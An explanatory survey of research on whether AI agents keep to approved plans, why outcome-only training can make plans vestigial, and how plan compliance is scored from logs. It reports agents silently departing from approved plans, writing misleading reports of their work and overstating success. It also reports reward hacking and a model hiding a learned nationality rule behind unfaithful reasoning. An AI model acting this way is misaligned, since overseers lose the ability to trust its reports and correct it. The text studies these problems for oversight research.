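# Whether AI agents follow approved plans, and how training on results weakens them

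## What an approved plan is and what it means to follow one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Before it starts work, an agent can write a plan, which is a list of the steps or subquestions that make up the task. An approved plan is one that a person, or a system the person trusts, has accepted as the way to do the task. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, defines a plan as a "bounded and reviewable decomposition" of what the user wants. Under this design, a plan on its own does not give an agent permission to act.

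The planner writes the plan and the executor carries it out. They may be the same model or two separate ones. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for running particle accelerators, separates planning from execution and lets operators approve, edit or reject individual steps before the software operates the machine. The documentation for Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a similar option, in which the agent proposes a research plan and waits for the user to change or approve it.

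Approving a plan does not by itself make the executor follow it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that repair software, describes their plans as only "advisory". The plan is text in the model's instructions. At each step the model chooses its next action based on everything in its context, which by then may include many error messages and file contents added after the plan. Some systems enforce the plan by making it hard for the executor to depart from it, but usually the executor is just told to follow it.

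### Why people approve plans

People are bad at the obvious alternative, which is approving every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users click without paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an automated classifier now screens actions by default on several subscription plans, and users reject only 3% of individual permission requests. That figure could be low because users are inattentive or because the agent mostly asks to do harmless things. Still, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives fatigue as the reason for Plan Mode, which shows users the whole plan at the start to edit and approve, so that they oversee the strategy rather than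 each step.

A plan also lists far fewer steps than the agent takes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed thousands of real coding sessions and found a median of about six planned steps and 59 recorded actions. The agent's closing report referred to roughly one action in eleven on average, so reading it can't replace reading the log.

Approving a plan lets someone spend a minute reading the plan instead of an hour reading the log of the work. But they can draw conclusions about the work only if the agent follows the plan. If it doesn't, the approval may do harm, because someone who has approved a sensible plan has less reason to read the log.

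### Adherence, reliance and vacuity

Suppose a city health department asks an agent whether a low-emission zone, which charges polluting vehicles to enter the centre, has reduced hospital admissions for childhood asthma. The agent proposes four subquestions and an official approves them:

1. How did admissions from inside the zone change between the three years before it opened and the three years after?
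2. How did admissions change over the same years in two named cities of similar size that have no zone?
3. Did measured nitrogen dioxide inside the zone fall?
4. Did hospitals change the way they record asthma during those years?

The official cares most about the second and fourth. Without them, a national decline or a change in paperwork could be mistaken for an effect of the zone.

Adherence is the degree to which the recorded actions match the steps of the plan. Here an auditor would check the log for the admissions figures, the two comparison cities, the pollution readings and the search for recording changes. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, score adherence separately from the quality of the plan and from whether the user's goal was met, because an agent can follow a poor plan exactly. Several groups compute adherence scores from logs.

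Reliance is how much an agent's actions would change if the plan changed. It can't be measured from the log of a single run, so the agent has to be run again with a different plan, such as one without the fourth subquestion, on recording practices. If the executor still looks into recording practices, the approved plan had little effect on its decision to do so the first time.

In practice, an agent's adherence to a plan can differ from its reliance on it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions of their software agents, Devstral-small still mostly went through the standard sequence of finding the bug, reproducing it, patching it and testing the patch. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence. Some of the two models' adherence under the standard plan was therefore habit. DeepSeek-R1 kept to the plan less closely than the other models, but the plan still affected what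 it did, since it solved far fewer problems once the plan was removed.

Reliance on the plan may not matter on a task where the agent would do the right thing anyway. It matters when the official wants something the agent would not do by default, or strikes out a step because the data are confidential. An executor that does not rely on the plan will carry on as before, and its perfect adherence on ordinary tasks would have given no warning. A vestigial plan is one that the model still writes although its actions no longer depend on it.

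Vacuity is a property of the plan itself. A vacuous plan is so general that almost any behaviour counts as following it. A simple test is to ask what log would violate the plan. For the four subquestions above there are plenty: a log with no comparison cities, or one with the wrong years. Now suppose the official had approved this list instead:

1. What background is relevant?
2. What evidence is available?
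3. How strong is the evidence?
4. What conclusion does it support?

The executor runs one search, opens the city's own press release, adds a sentence calling the figures official and therefore reliable, and concludes that the zone worked. An auditor can tick all four items, so adherence is complete. If we delete the third item and run the agent again, it makes the same search, opens the same page and writes the same sentence, so there is no reliance. The plan is also vacuous, because hardly any log of a research task could violate it, and the official has learned nothing from the audit.

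Plans can be more or less vacuous, and some vacuity is unavoidable. A plan that named every search and page would be as long as the work and no easier to check. People approve plans because they are short, but shortening a plan tends to remove details that would have ruled things out. Useful plans are probably short ones that still specify the choices the approver cares about, such as the comparison cities named here.

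### Silent departure, open replanning and failure

Problems can also emerge after a plan is approved. Suppose one of the two comparison cities turns out to publish no admissions data. The executor could tell the official, propose another city and wait for an answer, which is open replanning. It could use the national average instead and write in its report that it had compared the zone with "similar cities", which is silent departure. Or it could search for the figures, fail to find them, and state that the second subquestion remains unanswered, which is a failure to carry out a step, but one the official can see and act on.

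Whether openly revising a plan should count as adherence depends on what the score is for. Jia and colleagues count the steps of a revised plan as adherence, which makes sense for someone debugging an agent. It is too lenient for someone who approved the original plan, because an executor could rewrite the plan to suit whatever it was about to do and then follow the new version. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* partly addresses this problem with a design that keeps versions of each plan, may require a fresh check when a plan changes after authorization, and records the actual execution separately. Forbidding all changes would be no better, because an executor that kept looking for figures that do not exist would still count as adhering to its plan.

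Users complain about all of these. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 accounts of agent failures from Reddit. In 11.5% of them, the agent departed from the expected or agreed course of execution. The researchers paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." In a further 10.3% the agent misreported its actions, in 4.5% it stopped before the task was complete, and in 0.5% it failed to adapt when circumstances changed. The researchers left out cases where the agent simply lacked the ability. These shares of complaints are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. When 73 experienced users reported which failures they had met, the ranking bore almost no relation to the one from Reddit.

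A silent departure from a plan can survive a check of the results. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark by changing working software so that it no longer did what its documentation required but still passed every existing test. In their example, a program that should score answers by exact match scores them by similarity of meaning, so the score measures something different. Because the researchers planted the changes themselves, the benchmark shows that such departures can pass existing tests, but not how often agents make them.

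The agent's own report can hide a departure too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further a session strayed from the agent's stated plan, the more its final report resembled the plan and the less it resembled the log. They do not infer any intent to deceive, and they studied plans that agents stated along the way, whether or not anyone had approved them. They also found that straying did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so a departure does not prove the work was bad, but a report that hides the departure keeps the reader from judging it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims by agents about their own work into four categories, one of which is overstated success. Claiming success at a failed step turns an honest failure into a silent departure.

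### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

Whether a model keeps to a plan depends partly on its training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward ones less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes a typical version. The model writes 16 answers to each question. The procedure calculates each answer's score by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four correct answers earn 1 and twelve wrong ones earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The score applies to the whole attempt, including any plan the model wrote at the start.

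The scoring rule can use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, or a process reward, which depends on the steps taken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and the process reward as a sum, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ, in which each term scores one step given the steps before it. In the asthma example, an outcome reward would check only the verdict on the zone, so an agent that guessed correctly from a press release would receive the full reward. A process reward could also score how the agent handled each subquestion. Researchers worry that outcome rewards weaken plans because these rewards don't depend on how the agent reached its answer.

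A process reward does not necessarily reward following an approved plan. In the best-known experiments, graders judged whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct, but nobody had approved the steps beforehand. The experiments were about the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first full comparison of the two methods, done at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. For the outcome version, the researchers had a model write 96 solutions per problem, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. For the process version, they trained the model to imitate worked solutions written by people. Error rates on the final answers were similar, at 23.5% for outcome training and 22.3% for process training. But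 among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% contained a faulty step after outcome training, compared with 11.4% after process training, though the graders disagreed enough to make both figures rough. For example, one outcome-trained solution used the statement "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the right number of face masks.

The gap could be larger outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues point out that in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards sound steps to some extent. They expect this to hold less well in other fields. They also caution that the written steps need not be the reasoning the model used internally. Their graders measured whether the steps were correct, but did not measure faithfulness, which is how well the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

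Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained reward models, which score solutions, and used them to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is also safer because it encourages models to follow "a process endorsed by humans", but they did not test this. The model that wrote the solutions received no reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show how either kind of reward changes a model's behaviour.

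Developers then moved toward rewarding outcomes. DeepSeek rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The company avoided learned reward models in this training, including those that score steps, because it had seen reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, gives another reason outcome rewards are popular: final answers can be checked reliably with few resources, while judging intermediate steps is resource-intensive and unreliable.

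Later work on process supervision needed less human labour. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces the change in mathematics from human labels to automatic estimates, for which a program lets a model continue from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Next came labels grounded in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Other work, such as *VeriGate* (2026), tries to add step-level scores while keeping the reliability of a checked final answer. For agents, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rewards built from rubrics, which split the quality of a software task into checkpoints and score the whole sequence of actions against them. This is closer to auditing an agent against a plan, but the checkpoints describe good work in general and may not match the steps a particular user approved.

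## Why rewarding only results can make a plan irrelevant

When only the final result earns a reward, the plan and the actions that follow it share a single score. Call the task *x*, the plan *p* and the executor's actions *a*, and write π for the probability that the model gives to a piece of text or an action. The model writes the plan first and then acts with the plan in view, so the probability of a whole attempt is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

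π(*p*, *a* | *x*) = π(*p* | *x*) · π(*a* | *x*, *p*)

Policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning that most language model training uses, estimate how to change the model's parameters so that the average reward *J* rises. The direction of that change is the gradient, written ∇. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient has one term for the plan and one for the actions, and the same reward *R* multiplies both:

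∇*J* = E[ *R* · ( ∇ log π(*p* | *x*) + ∇ log π(*a* | *x*, *p*) ) ]

E is the average over many attempts. When the health department's agent copies a correct verdict from the press release, training makes it more likely both to copy and to write the four subquestions it ignored. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts it, "one final reward supervises many tokens", where a token is a word or piece of a word.

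If the actions don't depend on the plan, success is equally likely after any plan, so these accidental rewards cancel out over many attempts and the plan term averages to zero. Training then neither improves the plans nor removes them, so a vestigial plan can persist.

The action term raises the probability of whatever the executor did before a success. If the same actions succeed under every plan, the executor learns to take them regardless of the plan. The formula doesn't compare the executor's actions under different plans, so it does nothing to preserve the executor's reliance on the plan. It doesn't penalise that reliance either. When following the plan is the surest way to succeed, an outcome reward makes the executor more likely to follow it.

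Giving the plan its own share of the credit doesn't change this. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a fuller version of the formula for agents that write a subgoal, act on it for several turns and then switch to another. Each kind of decision gets its own term, weighted by how much that decision improves the expected result. The extra precision improves training. The paper's agent completed 97.4% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 6.6 points above the best earlier method. But all the weights come from the task's reward, so an executor that reached the goal while ignoring its subgoal would earn as much as one that pursued it. The agent also wrote its own subgoals, and nobody approved them.

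### A shortcut that works slightly more often

Suppose an agent reaches the right verdict 70% of the time when it follows its plan and 80% of the time when it takes a shortcut, such as copying the press release. These numbers are invented, but a gap like this could easily arise if the plan requires a comparison that the data barely support and press releases are usually right. Suppose also that the agent takes the shortcut on 10% of its attempts at the start of training.

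Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simple model of this situation. They treated a language model as a mixture of fixed ways of behaving and let training change only how often the model uses each. The arithmetic is easiest under the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities. Under the rule given in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), each update multiplies an option's probability by the exponential of its expected reward times a step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If *w* is the share of attempts that use the shortcut, the logarithm of its odds grows at a rate equal to the gap in reward:

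d/d*t* log( *w* / (1 − *w*) ) = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

Going from 10% to 90% use multiplies the odds by 81, from 1:9 to 9:1. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the change takes 4.39 / 0.10, or about 44 units of training time. The length of a unit depends on the step size, so only comparisons between times are meaningful. Meanwhile, average success rises from 71% to 79%. A developer who watches only the success rate would see this modest improvement but miss that the agent has gone from usually following its plan to usually ignoring it.

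Now add a bonus to the reward whenever the agent follows the plan:

| Bonus for following the plan | Reward for following | Reward for the shortcut | Effect on shortcut use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Rises from 10% to 90% in 44 units |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Rises from 10% to 90% in 88 units |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Stays at 10% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Falls from 10% to 1% in 48 units |

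A bonus for following the plan reverses the trend if it is larger than the gap and the grader can tell whether the agent really followed the plan. A smaller bonus only delays the trend.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed ordinary gradient ascent, which has the same turning point but a different speed. The log-odds grow at 2*w*(1 − *w*) times the gap, so an option that the model rarely tries spreads slowly. The climb from 1% to 10% takes about 474 units, compared with 24 under the natural gradient, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 133. A shortcut that the model never tries doesn't spread at all. Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that when two options tie for the highest reward and others do worse, ordinary gradient ascent increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. An agent that begins with a strong habit of following plans might therefore keep it if the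 shortcut earns no more reward.

Real training changes the behaviours themselves as well as the mixture, but Barzdukas and colleagues found that a small language model could behave much as their equations predict. They taught it two personas, one that answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and one that did the reverse. After outcome training on A alone, the model always used the persona that answered A, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero even though the questions were identical. Because they had built in the two personas, the experiment shows that training can select between behaviours in this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

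### Planners and executors trained together

The worry about joint training is older than language model agents. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues at DeepMind described a game-playing system in which a "Manager" network set goals and a "Worker" network chose the moves. The goals were directions in the system's internal representation of the game. The researchers connected the networks so that the Manager's goals always influenced the Worker's moves, but they expected that training the whole system on the game score would deprive the goals of "any semantic meaning". The goals would still affect the moves, but only as arbitrary signals between the two networks.

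To fix this, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the Manager separately to pick directions that led to high scores, and gave the Worker a bonus for moving in the direction set. This bonus is an early form of the adherence bonus in the worked example. They also described two problems in earlier systems that learned sub-skills and a chooser together. Either one sub-skill took over the whole task, or the chooser switched at every step, leaving the sub-skills with no role.

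Someone approving a plan in English would find it harder to notice that the plan's words had lost their meaning than that the agent had stopped relying on the plan. If "compare two similar cities" came to trigger some other routine, deleting the sentence would still change the agent's actions, so a test of reliance would come out positive. Whether this happens to plans in ordinary language is a separate empirical question, since language models start out with a good grasp of what the words mean.

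When language models divide planning and execution between them, the executing model can stop doing its share. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system in which one agent proposes plans and monitors progress while another carries out the reasoning. Both learn from whether the final answer is correct. During training, the reasoning agent came to contribute little, often returning a blank response or a summary of what the planner had written. The planner ended up solving the problems itself, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

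Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to the training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed, each turn of the short one counts three times as much, so training favours exchanges in which an agent does little. The same division should also make short failures count more heavily against the model, so the bias towards brevity probably depends on successes being common. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Nobody had approved the plans in this system, but the case shows that training on results does not always keep the roles of planner and executor separate.

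### Reasoning left over from training

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, makes a related argument about the chain of thought. Early in training, text that states the right rule tends to come before right answers, so training reinforces the text. Later the model may learn to get the answer straight from the prompt. The text then makes no difference to the reward, and training has no systematic tendency to delete it. Biddulph describes a race between explicit and implicit ways of reaching the answer, in which the model keeps whatever mixture of the two it has when learning stops. Because text can be left over from earlier training in this way, its presence is weak evidence that the model uses it.

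Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), in which Arditi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to act as a loan officer. For each invented applicant, the model wrote its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection. In the main version, the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model earned up to 2 points for a correct recommendation and up to 1 more for a valid answer in the right format. It received no reward for the content of its reasoning.

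The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It gave ordinary financial reasons that suited each verdict and never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

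Biddulph had Arditi force the model to give a recommendation immediately, to test whether it needed to reason first. The model still followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning, compared with about 50% for guessing. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial, and thinks the rate fell from 99.5% because the format was unfamiliar.

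But in a different test, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed, and changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. So when the reasoning was present, the model mostly followed it, even when it conflicted with the rule the model had learned.

The two results are compatible. The model can usually apply the rule without writing anything, but when it does write, it bases its verdict on that text. By the definitions used here, the reasoning is unfaithful because it hides the real reason for the verdict, but it isn't fully vestigial because changing it would change the answer. One commenter argued that the model relies on the text only because it is convenient, and that longer or more varied training would remove this reliance. Another pointed out that the reasoning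 often ends by stating the conclusion, for example that the applicant is likely to repay, so it is unsurprising that the recommendation agrees. When Arditi deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue from there, only about 37% of recommendations stayed the same.

The experiment examined a model's stated reasoning on a task simple enough to solve at a glance, and it involved no plan for anyone to approve. It is relevant to plans because training on outcomes taught the model a rule that never appeared in its written reasoning.

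A reader of Biddulph's post replied that useless text should mostly disappear if developers penalize the model for length. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but warned that it might also teach the model to pack hidden information into fewer words. A more basic limitation for approved plans is that a length penalty can remove an unused plan but can't make the executor use one. If the system requires a plan before work begins, the model may minimize the penalty by writing a short, vacuous one. Penalizing the length of the whole attempt could even speed up the loss of adherence, because following a plan usually takes more steps than a shortcut. In the worked example, an extra penalty of 0.05 for following the plan would widen the gap to 0.15 and cut the time from 44 units to 29.

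### Tasks that need the steps

The model can take a shortcut in these examples because it can get the answer without the intermediate work. On tasks that require this work, an outcome reward can teach the model a procedure that nobody wrote down.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a puzzle about chains. The model is given a starting point and a jumbled list of arrows that form two separate chains of *n* points each, and it has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with a fixed number of layers can always do this in a single step. A one-layer transformer can do it by writing down one point after another until it reaches an end. It could follow the arrows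 directly, but a model that wandered back and forth along the right chain would also eventually reach the last point and earn the reward.

Whether outcome training finds the direct method depends on the data. Suppose a fixed share *c* of the training puzzles start within a fixed number of steps of the end, however long the chains are, and all the others start far from the end. Then, for any ε > 0, after training time of order *n*² / (*c*ε²), the model follows the correct arrow at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem holds for new puzzles of any difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think they could remove the requirement that the other puzzles start far away with a better proof.

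If every training puzzle starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model learns almost nothing for a time that grows exponentially with *n*. An untrained model that starts this far away will almost certainly jump between the chains before it reaches an end, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish on either one. It is right about half the time whatever it does at each step, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. When the model starts near the end, it sometimes gets there before it jumps, so steps in the right direction make a reward more likely.

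The proof covers a one-layer network with simplified mathematics and a slight initial preference for following the arrows forwards. Experiments on a larger model gave similar results. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another, rewarding it for the final answer and the required format. The model solved 52.9% of new problems at difficulty 15 when trained only at that level, 96.2% when trained on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% when the mix stopped at 10. In a version of the task with a single chain of equations, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back to its start and then calculated forwards.

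So rewarding only the outcome can teach a model to work step by step and to keep doing so, even though the steps aren't scored. But the model found these steps itself. An approved plan might require a second check of every value, or a slower method that a person can follow more easily, and the theorem gives no reason to expect those to last. In the asthma example, the comparison of cities would be safe from being dropped this way only if the agent couldn't reliably reach the verdict without it.

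*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on a wider range of reasoning tasks, outcome training did not reliably increase the influence of the reasoning on the answer. A model may also need intermediate text without using its meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) found that models trained on reasoning unrelated to the problem performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. A drop in success after someone deletes a plan is therefore only partial evidence that the model was using the plan's content.

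### Ought's case for supervising the process

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued for avoiding outcome training where possible. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based, which use "human-understandable task decompositions", to outcome-based, and expected most real systems to fall in between.

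Their practical reason for preferring process is that many of the tasks people most want help with, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, have outcomes that arrive too late to train on, or never arrive. People often trust such work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, without having watched many similar telescopes unfold. The authors also prefer process for safety, because they think reward hacking could be catastrophic once AI systems are powerful enough.

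Stuhlmüller and Byun also explain why a good decomposition might not last. A team can start with meaningful components, then train them all to improve one overall measure. This will nearly always improve that measure, but it "messes with the meaning of the components" until nobody can interpret them separately. End-to-end training had already displaced structured systems for vision and language in this way. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that an advanced process-based system could prevent this by having one part review proposed changes and reject any that blur a component's role, though they admit that this is less stable than outcome training.

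A commenter doubted that the people running such a system would ever add that rule, given the pressure to improve results. In the worked example, the shortcut succeeds 80% of the time and the plan 70%, so protecting the plan could lower measured success by up to ten points, a loss a competitor may not accept. The case for protecting the plan is stronger where the measure is poor. If the 80% comes from a grader who accepts press releases too readily, part of the ten-point advantage isn't real, and the plan would have exposed that. Ought's argument applies to human-designed decompositions in general, including approved plans, but the post supports it with reasons and examples rather than an experiment.

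### Predictions that separate the two views

Both the erosion of plans and the growth of useful steps follow from the same formula, so the disagreement is about which is more common in practice. If erosion is more common, deleting the plan should hurt the agent's success less and less as outcome training goes on, even though the agent still writes plans of the usual length. If the demands of the task usually keep steps in place, deleting the plan should hurt just as much or more as training continues, at least on tasks too long for the model to solve in one go. Simple tasks can't settle this, because both sides expect models to stop needing plans for them.

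Penalizing long plans should also show whether the agent needs its plan to succeed. If it doesn't, it should shorten the plan drastically and succeed about as often as before. If it does, its success rate should fall as the plan gets shorter.

Developers could predict how training on results will affect adherence by first comparing how often the agent succeeds on the same tasks when it follows its plan and when it departs from it. If departures succeed more often, training should make them more common, and a bonus for following the plan should stop the trend only if it exceeds the difference. If following the plan works better, adherence should rise without a bonus.

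The most informative test for someone who approves plans is to replace the plan with a different one that would work equally well. Only an agent that relies on the approved plan will change what it does. An agent that has just learned to work in steps may continue with its own steps, with little change in its success rate.

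## How closely agents keep to a given plan, judged from their logs

Checking whether an agent's recorded actions match its plan is simpler than testing whether the agent relies on that plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) checked this in 16,991 logs from agents that repair software, in *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, previously titled *From Plan to Action*.

The study measured the agents' actions, not their stated reasoning. The plan came with the agent software and was the same for every task. No user had approved it for a particular job, but the agents received it as an instruction, so their situation was much like that of an agent given an approved plan.

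### Four phases and eight settings

All the agents ran on SWE-agent, an open-source program that gives a language model tools to read, edit and run code. Its default instructions set out four phases. In navigation, the agent finds and reads the files relevant to the bug. In reproduction, it writes a test that fails because of the bug. In the patch phase, it edits the code, and in validation, it reruns its tests and writes more to check the edit.

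Liu and colleagues compared this standard plan with seven alternatives:

| Setting | What the instructions asked for |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
| No plan | Fix the issue, with no phases given |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Added tests | The standard plan, with the project's existing tests run at the start and the end |
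| Added summary | The standard plan, then a summary of the changes |
| New order | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminders | The standard plan, repeated every five steps |

The researchers ran each setting with four models. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they act. DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model, and Devstral-small is a smaller coding model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current agents follow plans. The tasks were 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software agents, and a small set from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and was designed to overlap less with training data.

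To compare a log with the plan, a program labels each action with the phase it belongs to. An action that fits none of the planned phases gets a label from outside the plan. The labels for one successful run by DeepSeek-R1 were N R R P V V V P V. The agent opened the buggy file (N), wrote and ran a test (R R), edited the file (P), wrote and ran a fuller test (V V V), edited the file again to cover unusual cases (P), and reran the test (V). The four broad phases leave out details such as how an agent set up its working environment.

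### From a log to a score

Write Φ for the set of phases in the plan and *S* for the set of phases that appear in the log, and let vertical bars count the members of a set. The score has three parts:

- Phase compliance = |Φ ∩ *S*| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order compliance = *L* / |Φ|. To find *L*, note the step at which each planned phase first appears, and list these step numbers in the order of the plan. *L* is the length of the longest rising sequence left after deleting any numbers that are out of place.
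- Phase fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *S*|, which falls when the agent does things that are not in the plan.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, meaning the cube root of their product.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts reproducing the bug at step 1, before it has read the code. It starts navigating at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. The plan's order is navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, so the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence is 1, 8, 10, which includes three of the four phases, so order compliance is 3/4. In another example, the agent navigates for three steps, patches at the fourth and submits its work. It skips reproduction and validation, so phase compliance is 2/4. Order compliance is also 2/4, because skipped phases can't be part of any sequence.

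| What the agent did | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four in order, plus one kind of action outside the plan | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Reproduced the bug before navigating | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigated and patched only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 |

The formula counts a skipped phase twice, which seems reasonable, since skipping a check is usually worse than doing it early. But it gives every phase the same weight. Suppose the health department's agent answered the first three subquestions in order but skipped the fourth, on changes in how hospitals record asthma. It would score 0.75 for phases, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.83 overall. The official, who considered that subquestion one of the two most important, might think the work worthless.

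### How the models compared

Devstral-small went through the standard phases in order on almost every task, but it lost points on phase fidelity because it also did things the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, where the report gave enough information to find the fault, and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a phase fidelity of 0.99, but it often left phases out or did them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance of the four.

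An agent can have low fidelity because it did useful work outside the plan. Much of what Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did outside the plan was running the project's existing tests, which helps to show whether a patch has broken something else. Liu and colleagues concluded that the standard plan was incomplete. Anyone using the score to monitor agents might want to look at fidelity separately, since an extra test and an unauthorized change to a database would lower it equally.

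Compliance can differ greatly between models. In a follow-up study, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks for three violations while the agent works: patching before finding the bug, finishing without a patch, and submitting a patch without validating it. On SWE-bench Pro, the monitor caught at least one of these in 80.7% of DeepSeek-V3's runs, 43.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 1.9% of MiniMax-M2.5's. MiniMax-M2.5 was also by far the best of the three at solving the tasks. With only three models, this is weak evidence that better agents skip fewer phases, but it does show that one model's compliance rate is a poor guide to another's.

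### Compliance and success

If following the plan helps, successful runs should have higher compliance scores than failed ones. They did for Devstral-small (*p* = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (*p* = 0.032). Successful runs also scored higher for DeepSeek-V3, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, failed runs scored higher, but that difference could also have been chance (*p* = 0.285).

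GPT-5 mini's result probably arises because it follows the plan more closely on harder bugs, which it also fails to fix more often. Compliance and failure then go together even if compliance helps on any given bug. Early stopping could exaggerate the link between compliance and success for the other models. An agent that gets stuck and stops early skips the later phases and fails, whether or not those phases would have led to a fix. The follow-up also found higher compliance in successful runs with its three models, but the same objection applies.

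Experiments that change the instructions are better evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models solved fewer problems. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed much of the standard sequence, and they solved only slightly fewer. The two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. DeepSeek-R1 had a far larger drop, even though it had followed the plan least when given it.

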